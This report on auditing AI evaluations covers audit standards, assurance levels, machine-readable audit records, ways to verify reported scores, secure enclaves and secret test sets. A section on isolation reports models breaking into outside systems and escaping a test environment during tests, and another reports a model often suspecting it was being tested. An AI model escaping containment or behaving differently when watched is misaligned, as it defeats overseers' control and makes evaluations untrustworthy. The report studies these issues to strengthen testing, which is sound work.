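Audit Cards leaves the details of each testing method to other guides. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) provide one for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. After consulting 23 experts, they set out 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation (the methods used to get the model's best performance), the results, a baseline such as human experts, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

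STREAM is mainly for developers' reports on their own models, so it doesn't cover an auditor's payment or independence. Two of its ideas would still improve any audit report. Testers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

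*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate STREAM. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any. The missing items included example questions, full details of elicitation, and conditions that would prove the conclusions wrong. All three assessors had helped write STREAM, but they let the companies comment on the scores before finalizing them.

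One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggests no progress. The models had to pick one correct answer to each question. The test's creators recommend a harder version, in which a model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

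Reed and colleagues also added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. However, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, according to a note under the chart, which gave the model an advantage in that comparison.

### Levels of access and assurance

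An auditor with more access to a system can support a stronger conclusion, because they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or overestimate a harmless one. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity, and gray-box access falls in between.

Brundage, of the auditing research institute AVERI, and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access, time and scope. Each level includes the access of the levels before it.

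| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access to the system | Access to the company | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | black-box access to several versions, reasoning text, token probabilities, safety filters on and off | a few internal documents, a list of key staff, written assurances | any deliberate concealment; abilities that are hard to elicit |
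| AAL-2, moderate | months; $1 million or more | gray-box access, removal of all safeguards, samples of training and testing logs | safety arguments, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | several years; several million dollars a year | white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion |
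| AAL-4, very high | continuous; several million dollars a year | tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | several independent teams, unannounced inspections | entirely new methods of evasion |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and did not expect the two highest levels before 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

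An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the system is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. At AAL-1, an auditor might typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but a better-equipped team with more time might find such evidence.

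The levels are useful labels for readers, but they leave out too much detail for a database. A team that gets white-box access for two weeks but interviews nobody has seen more of the model than AAL-2 requires and much less of the company. A record should therefore list each kind of access separately, alongside the level. It should also list refusals, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason. A blank field isn't enough to justify such a conclusion, since the auditor may never have asked for access.

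Companies have good reason to limit auditors' access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or the model itself. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or in a secure environment, which should also stop the company from watching the tests. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

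Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report include sections on the scope and exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasoning and the auditor's recommendations. The company may correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions, and the final record should include those responses where appropriate. Each certification should name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when those conditions change materially. No one has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material. AEF-1, a separate standard from a group of AI evaluators, requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest.

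### OSCAL

Cybersecurity auditors already have a format that software can read, called OSCAL. NIST developed it with industry to automate security and compliance work, according to the agency's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language*. The format consists of several linked files. The example below is invented.

| OSCAL file | Contents for one requirement |
|---|---|
| Control catalogue | "Limit failed logins" |
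| Profile | for this class of system, the limit is five |
| System security plan | the login server locks an account after five failures |
| Assessment plan | enter wrong passwords until the server locks the account |
| Assessment results | the server locked it after the fifth attempt, so the system satisfies the requirement |
| Plan of action and milestones | nothing here; after a failure, the repair and its deadline |

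Each file points to the one before it. NIST's *The Anatomy of OSCAL Models* shows that the results import the assessment plan, which imports the security plan, which imports a profile, which imports the catalogue. The requirement keeps the same ID throughout, so a program can start with "limit failed logins" and find the test, the observation and the server log that supports it, or start with a failed test and find the requirement behind it. It can also list every requirement in the profile that has no finding. This is probably the most valuable search, because a reader of an ordinary report can easily overlook a test that the auditor never ran.

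NIST advertises that automation with OSCAL can cut audits from months to minutes. That may be realistic for assembling documents and repeating automatic checks, but not for interviewing staff or inventing a new attack.

### How far OSCAL carries over to AI

*Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025) presents OSCAL as suitable for any domain, with examples from healthcare, finance and workplace safety. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) tries it on AI and adds 16 properties, including the metric, the threshold and the reason for it, and links to the risk and the company policy behind each check.

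Their main example is a credit-scoring model and a dataset of 1,000 people. Some of the checks use a ratio called disparate impact:

disparate impact = rate of positive outcomes in one group / rate in the other group

Under the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline against discrimination in hiring, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The software calculated a ratio of 0.818 for gender, which passed, and 0.286 for age, which failed even a looser threshold of 0.50. It then created a risk entry for the age result and an open item in the plan of action. An auditor could follow the links from the failed check to the risk it was meant to control.

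The example also shows that a valid file can contain unexplained results. The paper reports a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes the 0.80 threshold, but it also gives positive rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and their ratio of 0.787 fails. The two ratios may come from different parts of the data or different definitions of a positive outcome, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. A schema check would accept either number. The paper also justifies the 0.80 threshold but not the 0.50 one, although the new format has a property for such justifications.

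Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also tested a medical imaging model, but no language models. The first author discloses having founded the company that maintains the software. The work shows that OSCAL can hold results from AI tests with numerical thresholds, but it is much weaker evidence about audits of general-purpose AI.

The main obstacle there is the catalogue. Security specialists can agree on a limit for failed logins, but there is no agreed test or threshold for "cannot reliably help with a cyberattack". Brundage and colleagues state that there are no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing advanced AI. NIST also avoids prescribing specific methods in its outline for a standard on AI testing, because they are changing so quickly. For now, a catalogue would consist largely of companies' promises and auditors' provisional criteria. It could still be useful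 if each entry had an author, a date and a reason, so that readers could see when two audits had used different criteria.

OSCAL's format for findings also fits AI poorly. In the version that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues used, a requirement is either satisfied or not satisfied. An auditor who searched for a dangerous ability for three weeks and found nothing hasn't shown either one. The format would need a third result, such as "no evidence found", with a link to the auditor's access and effort.

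Extensions create another problem, because programs ignore properties they don't recognise. This keeps old software working, but two programs could accept the same file while only one displays the reason for a threshold. The links in OSCAL are worth copying for AI audits, but someone still has to write the shared vocabulary.

### A small Dutch attempt

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations has tried a simpler approach. Its *AMT Reporting Standard* explains that a team at the ministry looked at Hugging Face's format for describing models and found that it had too little detail on metrics and no place for bias tests or regulatory assessments. The team therefore designed its own format as part of a set of tools for managing government algorithms.

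The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Algorithm Management Toolkit (AMT) Reporting Standard* has three kinds of file. A system card describes the whole system, including its purpose, legal basis and human involvement. It can link to model cards, which contain test results, and to assessment cards, which contain regulatory assessments. An early version, 0.1a4, requires an assessment card to include only a name, a date, questions and answers. Remarks, authors and times are optional.

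A small public body could fill in such a card in an afternoon, but the card has no fields for the assessor's access or conflicts of interest, or for an expiry date. Answers are plain text, so an official who writes "we tested the system for bias" can't link that sentence to a particular result in the model card. The format can hold questionnaires, but an auditor would need to add the links.

The ministry still labelled version 0.1a14 as work in progress. It has since renamed the format the Algorithm Reporting Standard and moved it to GitHub, where other organisations can follow the work.

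### Finding the audits

An audit report is useful only if people can find it. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to get a bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 of them, or less than 5%.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers have considerable freedom to decide whether a tool falls under the law. An outsider can't tell whether an employer was exempt, hid its audit, or failed to get one.

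Gillmor and Gerchick (2025) propose a technical fix for part of this problem in their December internet draft, *Automated Discovery Of Audit Reports (audits.json)*. A company would put a file called audits.json at a fixed address on its website. The file would list the relevant business operations, the laws that apply to them and links to the audit reports. A regulator or researcher could then collect reports from thousands of companies automatically.

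The draft was due to expire on 7 June 2026. IANA's *Well-Known URIs*, the official register of such fixed addresses, still had no entry for audits.json in a version that includes additions from September 2026. But the idea is sensible and cheap, and a public body could adopt it without waiting for a formal internet standard.

The file would work best if companies had to publish it even when they have no audits, with a reason such as "no automated hiring tools". A public archive should also keep copies, because a company could quietly remove an unfavourable report from its own website.

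### A minimal audit record

The following sketch combines these ideas for the invented audit of Tern 2. It points to the test records instead of copying their contents.

```json
{
  "audit_id": "north-audit/tern-2/2026-11",
  "claim": {
    "text": "Fewer than one in three replies is toxic.",
    "source": "Example Lab, Tern 2 model card, version 3"
  },
  "system": {
    "model": "example-lab/tern-2",
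    "version": "2026-09-14",
    "version_confirmed_by": "developer only",
    "safety_filter": "off"
  },
  "access": {
    "model": "black_box",
    "documents": ["test plan"],
    "refused": ["version with customer safety filter"],
    "dates": ["2026-10-05", "2026-10-26"],
    "assurance_level": "AAL-1"
  },
  "criteria": [{
    "id": "C1",
    "text": "Toxic share below 0.333 with a 500-token limit",
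    "source": "chosen by auditor before testing"
  }],
  "methods": "Repeat of Safe Replies; people checked 200 grades",
  "evidence": [
    {"id": "E1",
     "record": "safe-replies/example-lab_tern-2/1790812800",
     "checksum": "a07c..."},
    {"id": "E2",
     "record": "safe-replies/example-lab_tern-2/1792800000",
     "checksum": "e35b..."}
  ],
  "findings": [{
    "criterion": "C1",
    "status": "not_satisfied",
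    "evidence": ["E2"],
    "reason": "Share was 0.38; E1 used a 20-token limit"
  }],
  "developer_edits": [{
    "request": "Remove the 0.38 result",
    "auditor_response": "refused"
  }],
  "interests": {
    "chosen_by": "Example Lab",
    "paid_by": "Example Lab",
    "other_ties": "none"
  },
  "expires": {
    "date": "2027-05-16",
    "or_after": ["new model version", "new safety filter"]
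  }
}
```

The `findings` entry works like the chain in OSCAL. A reader can trace "not satisfied" to criterion C1 and evidence E2, then open the test record and read the replies. The reader can also see that the company refused access to the version with its safety filter, so the finding may not apply to what customers see.

Existing efforts cover many of these fields, but often only as advice for people writing a report.

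| Field | Guidance for written reports | Field that software can read |
|---|---|---|
| `claim` | none as a separate item | none |
| `system` | Audit Cards, STREAM | OSCAL, Dutch standard |
| `access` | Audit Cards, assurance levels | none with separate entries for access and refusals |
| `criteria` | STREAM | OSCAL, but without agreed criteria for advanced AI |
| `methods` | Audit Cards, STREAM | OSCAL |
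| `evidence` | Brundage and colleagues | OSCAL, but without a standard link to AI test records |
| `findings` | Brundage and colleagues | OSCAL, but without "no evidence found" |
| `developer_edits` | the company's responses only | none |
| `interests` | Audit Cards, AEF-1 | none |
| `expires` | Audit Cards, Brundage and colleagues | a date in OSCAL, but no list of events |

The claim and the developer's edits are the clearest gaps, and both are easy to fill. An auditor can copy the claim word for word, link to its source, and list the changes the developer requests while reviewing the draft. Corrections of simple factual errors belong on the list too, so that readers can distinguish them from attempts to soften a finding.

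Software could use the auditor's logs to fill in the model version, the dates and the links to test records, leaving perhaps a page to type. If the replies in E2 were too dangerous to publish, the auditor could follow STREAM's approach and replace the link with a signed statement from a government institute that had read them.

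## How to check that a reported result is true

Suppose 360 of Tern 2's 1,000 replies were toxic, but Example Lab's record gives the score as 0.31 instead of 0.36. The company could have typed the wrong number, perhaps by accident. It could also have changed 50 grades from toxic to non-toxic, replaced 50 toxic replies, or tested a safer model than the one it sells. In all four cases the record would be complete and correctly formatted, and each case takes a stronger check to catch than the one before.

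### Checking the form

Running a schema validator takes almost no effort, but it would accept 0.31 because that number is within the allowed range. Every Eval Ever's validator also checks that the files a record mentions exist, according to Batzner and colleagues. The database's maintainers never overwrite an accepted record. They handle errors through separate corrections and retractions, so readers can still see what Example Lab first reported.

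Simple arithmetic can reveal more errors. If Tern 2's score of 0.36 were mistyped as 0.31, adding up the grades in the item-level file would expose the mistake, because the file would still contain 360 toxic replies. The standard error would not expose it, because √(p(1 − p)/n) rounds to 0.015 for both scores. Some false scores are detectable even without that file. A single run of CORE-Bench's 45 tasks can give 19 passes (42.2%) or 20 (44.4%), so a score of 43.5% must be wrong.

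### Grading the stored outputs again

If Example Lab changed 50 grades from toxic to harmless, the grades add up to the false score, but some of them no longer fit the replies. The file now has 690 replies marked harmless, of which 50 are toxic. A checker who reads m of the 690 at random will find at least one of the 50 with a probability of about:

1 − (1 − 50/690)^m

For 40 replies, this comes to 95%. At a minute per reply, the check takes 40 minutes. The checker must choose the sample, and only after the company has published the file's checksum. Otherwise, the company could fix the chosen replies before they are checked.

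AI judges make mistakes, so one wrong grade doesn't prove fraud, and the checker may have to read more replies to estimate the error rate. If a test has fixed answers, a program can regrade the whole file in seconds, and any disagreement with the reported grades needs an explanation.

Re-scoring proves that the score follows from the stored replies, but not that Tern 2 wrote them. The same limit applies to a NIST challenge on AI-written code, in which teams upload files of outputs instead of submitting their models.

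### Running the test again

If Example Lab replaced 50 toxic replies with harmless ones, the only way to find out is to generate new replies from Tern 2. Rerunning a test costs about as much as the original, which was $87 to $412 for each of the CORE-Bench agents. Testing a subset is cheaper, but 100 prompts would be too few to detect a 5-point difference reliably, as with the spot checks in Inspect Evals. With all 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two runs is about 2.1 points at most, so a 5-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

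A mismatch can have innocent causes, such as a different inference engine or, as in the HELM re-run, a library update that changed the questions. A match isn't conclusive either, because Example Lab hosts Tern 2 itself and could send the auditor's requests to a safer version. It also receives the questions each time someone runs the test.

### Signing the log

Digital signatures take much less work than a rerun, but they protect against different problems. The tester's software calculates a hash of the log and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the log has changed since signing. The calculation is quick, and most of the work is protecting the key.

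If Example Lab signs its own log, the signature proves only that the company vouches for the file, since it could also sign a false log. Signatures are more useful when an outside auditor runs the test and signs the log, because the company can't then alter it unnoticed. Signatures could also confirm who made each change in Inspect's edit history.

Testers can publish the signed hashes in a public register that allows additions but no deletions. This makes it hard to backdate a result or quietly withdraw one. If they also register each run before it starts, readers can see that a result is missing when testers don't publish an unfavourable run.

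The company that runs the model could sign its outputs too, which would stop a tester from inventing replies and attributing them to the model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype for this, meant to link each output to a particular set of model weights.

### Running the test in secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that the computer's owner can't read it, and holds a secret key from the factory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how such a chip can provide evidence about a test:

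1. As the enclave starts, the system hashes each layer of software before running it.
2. The chip signs the hashes. The signed report is called an attestation.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software they expect. The report must include a random number that the auditor has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. If everything matches, the company sends its encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted questions.
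5. After both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result.

The hashes are most useful when outsiders can build the software from its source code and get the same values. Otherwise, they show only that the software hasn't changed, not what it does.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the score with an attestation that includes hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The service that customers use would also run in an enclave, giving each customer evidence that their reply came from the tested model. This would catch the last of Example Lab's tricks. It would not catch a bad test, because an enclave can attest to a score from a scorer that accepts "117" for "17".

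Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
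| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave run cost 2.2 times as much as a run on the same number of cores without an enclave, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. The paper reports that the enclave run cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU run, but the prices in the table give a ratio of about 48. The figure of 21.7 fits the run without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours.

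The prototype also had to compress the model to 4-bit precision, which probably explains much of the shortfall in its MMLU score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could deploy the full model and use an attested conversion to convince others that auditing the compressed model is a valid approximation of auditing the full one. The attestation is not enough to show this, because it proves only that the compressed model was made from the full one, and the two may behave differently.

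Enclaves with GPUs should have much lower overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected it to be as low as five times, and later figures are lower, although they measure different things. *PAL*M* (2026) reports an increase of at most 0.5% in the running time of a translation test from the measurements needed to prove an evaluation. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a complete attestation took about 1.2 seconds on a system with a recent NVIDIA GPU, but the experiment didn't include an AI evaluation.

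### The Gemini pilot

The most realistic trial so far used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights are secret. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content. Both tests used OpenMined's PySyft software. OpenMined's earlier trial with Anthropic had used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

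*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts, but the technical report supports a weaker conclusion. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the system software or inspect all of Google's code for running the model. Under the planned safeguard, each side could hide parts of its code only if those parts called only approved functions that can't send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to fit this rule was too much work for the pilot, and AVERI accepted the setup after learning of the problem.

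The choice of cloud provider matters because enclaves protect poorly against someone with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that users must still trust the provider to guard the hardware against physical attacks. In the pilot, AVERI therefore relied on Google to protect the prompts from Google. A neutral provider would be a clear improvement.

The pilot shows that two organisations can run a secret test on a secret commercial model, but the report gives no scores or measured overhead. Its overhead figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. Most of them work for organisations that took part, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google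 among its early funders, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

Errors around the enclave can undo its protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in an AI service that uses enclaves. In one, the system loaded settings after hashing its software, so an insider could have added malicious code without changing the hash.

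*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems and suggests a unified format for attestations. A test record could then link to the attestation and name whoever verified it. The US government's AI testing centre, then named CAISI, agreed to study confidential tests with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. For now, secure hardware makes most sense for high-stakes tests with secret questions. For ordinary benchmarks, publishing the outputs and regrading a random sample would catch many errors at a small fraction of the cost.

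### Open tests and secret questions

These checks are easiest when the questions are public. Outsiders can then find errors in answer keys and rerun the test, as they did with Terminal-Bench. But public questions can enter a model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that such leaks raise scores, especially for larger models.

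Secret questions avoid this problem, but readers have to trust whoever wrote them, because outsiders can't check the answer key for errors. The questions also may not stay secret, because testing a model over the internet sends its developer every question in readable form. The developer may promise not to store them, but the tester has no easy way to check. With open-weight models, testers can avoid this risk by running the model on their own computers.

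### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST launched a program in which it holds secret test data as a neutral party. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST tests leading models on them. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST tests models in the order they arrive and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty.

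According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. Any model may enter if it works with the program's software interface and its provider accepts the rules. The FAQs don't specify whether NIST runs every model on its own machines or contacts some over the internet. If NIST contacted a model over the internet, the developer would receive the questions.

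The first three tests use images. In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single model, identified only as "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better in all three tests, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Items | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Dot Control | 641 | estimate the probability that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
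| Human Genome Variant Curation | 10,000 | decide whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Public Safety Visual Event Recognition | 3,000 | decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Quantum Dot Control* (2026) shows how much a tester can publish without revealing the questions. (Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons.) The specification describes the images' origin, the labelling method and the scoring formula, and reports that four experts independently inspected every label. It mentions a fixed prompt but doesn't print it, although the wording can change a score.

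The formula also puts the example model's 0.27 in perspective. For each image, the score is the average squared difference between the model's three probabilities and the three correct ones. Suppose a program ignores the images and always answers ⅓, ⅓, ⅓. If the correct answer is "one dot" with certainty, its error is:

((⅓)² + (⅔)² + (⅓)²) / 3 = 2/9 ≈ 0.22

The error is smaller if the correct answer is itself uncertain, so this program's average error can never exceed 0.22. Example Model 1 did worse than that. On the genetics test, tossing a coin would give an average error rate of 0.50, which is also lower than the model's 0.56. These scores may reflect hard tasks or a poor setup, but the results table should include a guessing baseline for comparison.

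NIST warns that three tests are weak evidence of how a model will do on other tasks, and that a result is not an endorsement. Participation is voluntary, and none of the first tests covers agents or dangerous abilities. The agency hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. Anyone who accepts the rules can join either track, so each result should include the data provider's name to let readers see whether that provider also developed one of the models.

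### A split design

A public body could combine most of the advantages of open and secret tests by publishing the harness, the prompt template, the scoring code and a sample of 1,000 questions, while keeping another 1,000 questions secret. Each year it would release the secret set as the new public sample and write a new secret set.

Before the first test, the body would publish a checksum of the sealed file. When it releases the questions, anyone could use the checksum to confirm that it didn't swap them after seeing the results. Independent experts would inspect the sealed questions in confidence and report how many errors they found. After the release, outsiders could look for the remaining errors, and the body could regrade the stored outputs. For subjects such as biological weapons, the body should keep even the retired questions private and let a government institute check them.

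If hosted models do not run in an enclave, the public body should test them all within a few days and then treat the test set as exposed. A developer who misses the testing period would wait for the next set.

The two sets also help detect training on public questions. Suppose a new model scores 82% on the public sample and 74% on the sealed set. The sealed questions may simply be harder, so the body also runs an older open-weight model whose training ended before it published either set. If this model scores 60% and 58%, about 2 points of the gap come from difficulty, leaving:

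(82 − 74) − (60 − 58) = 6 points

If the four scores were independent, the standard error of this figure would be about 2.9 points, so the 6 points are just over twice the standard error. That is reason to investigate but not proof. With 200 questions in each set, the standard error would be about 6.4 points, which would make the comparison nearly useless. The method is also rough because different questions can be hard for different models, so using several older models would be better than using one.

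Replacing the questions makes scores from different years harder to compare. The body can also use the older models to check whether a new set is harder, because it can run them without revealing the questions to anyone. If they all score 5 points lower than last year, the new set is probably harder. Each record should name the set and its checksum, so that nobody mistakes the lower scores for a decline in the models.

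### Isolation from the outside world

Models from several developers reached real outside systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into such systems. Their instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, which also hosts the Every Eval Ever database.

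A record that lists only "sandbox: docker" doesn't show whether the container could reach the internet. The tester should record the intended network access, how and when someone checked it, and any outside contact found afterwards. The record should also include what the model was told about its environment, because a model told that every system is simulated may act differently from one told that some are real. Network access can also affect an ordinary score, since an agent might look up the answers. If the tester removes affected items, the record should list them and give the score with and without them.

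### Suspicion of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use, so its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of safety. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show that the model was convinced it was being tested, or that it changed its behaviour.

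If a model raises the possibility that it is being tested in 96% of cases, comparing those cases with the rest hardly works. In a test with 200 cases, the rest would be only eight. Those eight may also differ in other ways, such as having more realistic scenarios.

The record should give the number of cases checked, the number in which the model raised the possibility, and the method for finding them. It should also state whether the tester could read the model's reasoning or only its final answers. Otherwise, a count of zero could mean that the model never mentioned a test or that nobody was able to look. For an invented cybersecurity test, the two conditions might look like this:

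```json
"test_conditions": {
  "network": {
    "intended_access": "none",
    "check": "outgoing connections blocked, 2026-10-05",
    "outside_contact": "none found in network log"
  },
  "environment_described_as": "simulation",
  "suspicion_of_test": {
    "cases_checked": 200,
    "cases_raised": 148,
    "method": "AI judge; people checked 50 cases",
    "reasoning_available": true
  }
}
```

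## Who maintains the tools and formats today

Test software and data formats need regular repair, so anyone who adopts them depends on the people who maintain them. Governments, volunteers and industry groups each maintain some of the main ones.

| Project | Who decides | Who pays | What users would keep if work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | the British government, at least for the institute's staff | the code, which anyone may develop further |
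| Every Eval Ever | its core maintainers | mainly contributors and their employers, by giving time | the schema, the converters and any copies of the database |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | member organisations, including AI companies | the published prompts, but not the secret ones |
| AI Verify and Moonshot | a foundation owned by a Singapore government agency | the agency and the foundation's members | the code |
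| NIST's guides | the US government | US taxpayers | the published texts |

### Inspect

The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, gave away its testing harness, Inspect. J.J. Allaire, who led Inspect's development, explained why in *UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect Testing Platform* (2024). The institute wanted governments, companies and researchers to use the same tools, and it expected sceptical outsiders to trust a harness more if they could examine it.

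If the British government dropped Inspect, the open licence would allow another group to continue from the latest version the same day. Finding people to make the frequent repairs it needs would be harder. An unmaintained copy would still run open-weight models on a tester's own computer, but it would gradually lose access to hosted models as companies changed their interfaces.

Inspect Evals, the library of tests for Inspect, has already passed from Arcadia Impact to Generality Labs. It survived because Generality Labs was willing to take it on, and a licence cannot guarantee that a new maintainer will be found.

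Allaire is only partly right to argue that open development makes Inspect serve a broad community instead of one organisation's narrow interests. Anyone can propose a repair, but the maintainers decide whether to accept it, and a tester who disagrees has to maintain a separate version. A second developer outside government should make Inspect less vulnerable to a single budget decision. How much less depends on who pays Meridian Labs and whether it could carry on without the institute. An organisation should ask about both before building all its testing on Inspect.

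### Every Eval Ever

Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the EvalEval Coalition. People at universities and at companies such as IBM, Meta and Cisco wrote its schema. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design and about 110 commented informally, according to Batzner and colleagues.

The project has three roles, and one person can hold several. Contributors submit results, converters or proposals. Community reviewers are volunteers who discuss proposals in their own field. Core maintainers check contributions, release new versions of the schema and make the final decision when people disagree. Contributors can become maintainers after several contributions, if the community accepts them.

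Maintainers approve small changes as they arrive, including new optional fields that don't disrupt existing files. Larger changes go through a longer process. For example, letting a record hold several models, so that it can describe a system with a router, might require rewriting every program that reads `model_info`. The contributor would describe the problem and a solution in public, and reviewers would discuss alternatives until they had settled their disagreements. The maintainers would then accept, modify, postpone or reject the change. They aim for consensus, but if they can't reach it, the majority decides and the schema's change log includes the minority's objections. The process is fair to people who object, but it has no deadline, and the 79 open comments in July 2026 suggest that decisions can be slow.

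The rules for accepted records are stricter. If a maintainer edited a record, anyone repeating an earlier analysis could get a different answer without knowing why. The maintainers therefore keep every accepted record unchanged and add information about any errors.

| Problem | What the maintainers do | What readers find |
|---|---|---|
| Example Lab misspelled its model's name | add a corrected record and link it to the old one | both records |
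| the score came from a faulty source file | mark the record as retracted, with a short reason | the old record and the notice |
| two testers used valid methods and got different scores | keep both, and perhaps mark them as disputed | both scores, with no ruling on which is right |
| the schema has a new version | offer a conversion tool where possible | the record in its old format |

When a record is replaced, the old one gets a new field, `superseded_by`, which contains the ID of its replacement. If the maintainers add this field to the original file, the file's checksum changes, and an audit report that cited the old checksum no longer matches the file. They could avoid this by keeping such notices in a separate file.

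Nobody had disputed a record when Batzner and colleagues described these rules, so it isn't clear how well the rules would work if a large company objected to a low score. The project rewards substantial contributions with co-authorship of a paper, which gives researchers more reason to write a converter than to repair it three years later.

### MLCommons and Singapore's tools

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that grew out of a set of speed tests for AI hardware. Its members include NVIDIA, Google and Meta, and membership fees help pay for its work. Employees of member companies join academics and other outside experts in the working groups that write its tests. This gives the consortium engineers who understand the systems, and companies are more likely to accept results from a test they helped design. But some of the people who work on AILuminate, its safety benchmark, are employed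 by companies whose models it grades. MLCommons reduces one risk, that companies will tune their models to the test, by keeping some prompts secret, such as the reserve set that AVERI used to test Gemini. If several large members left, the consortium would lose money and staff.

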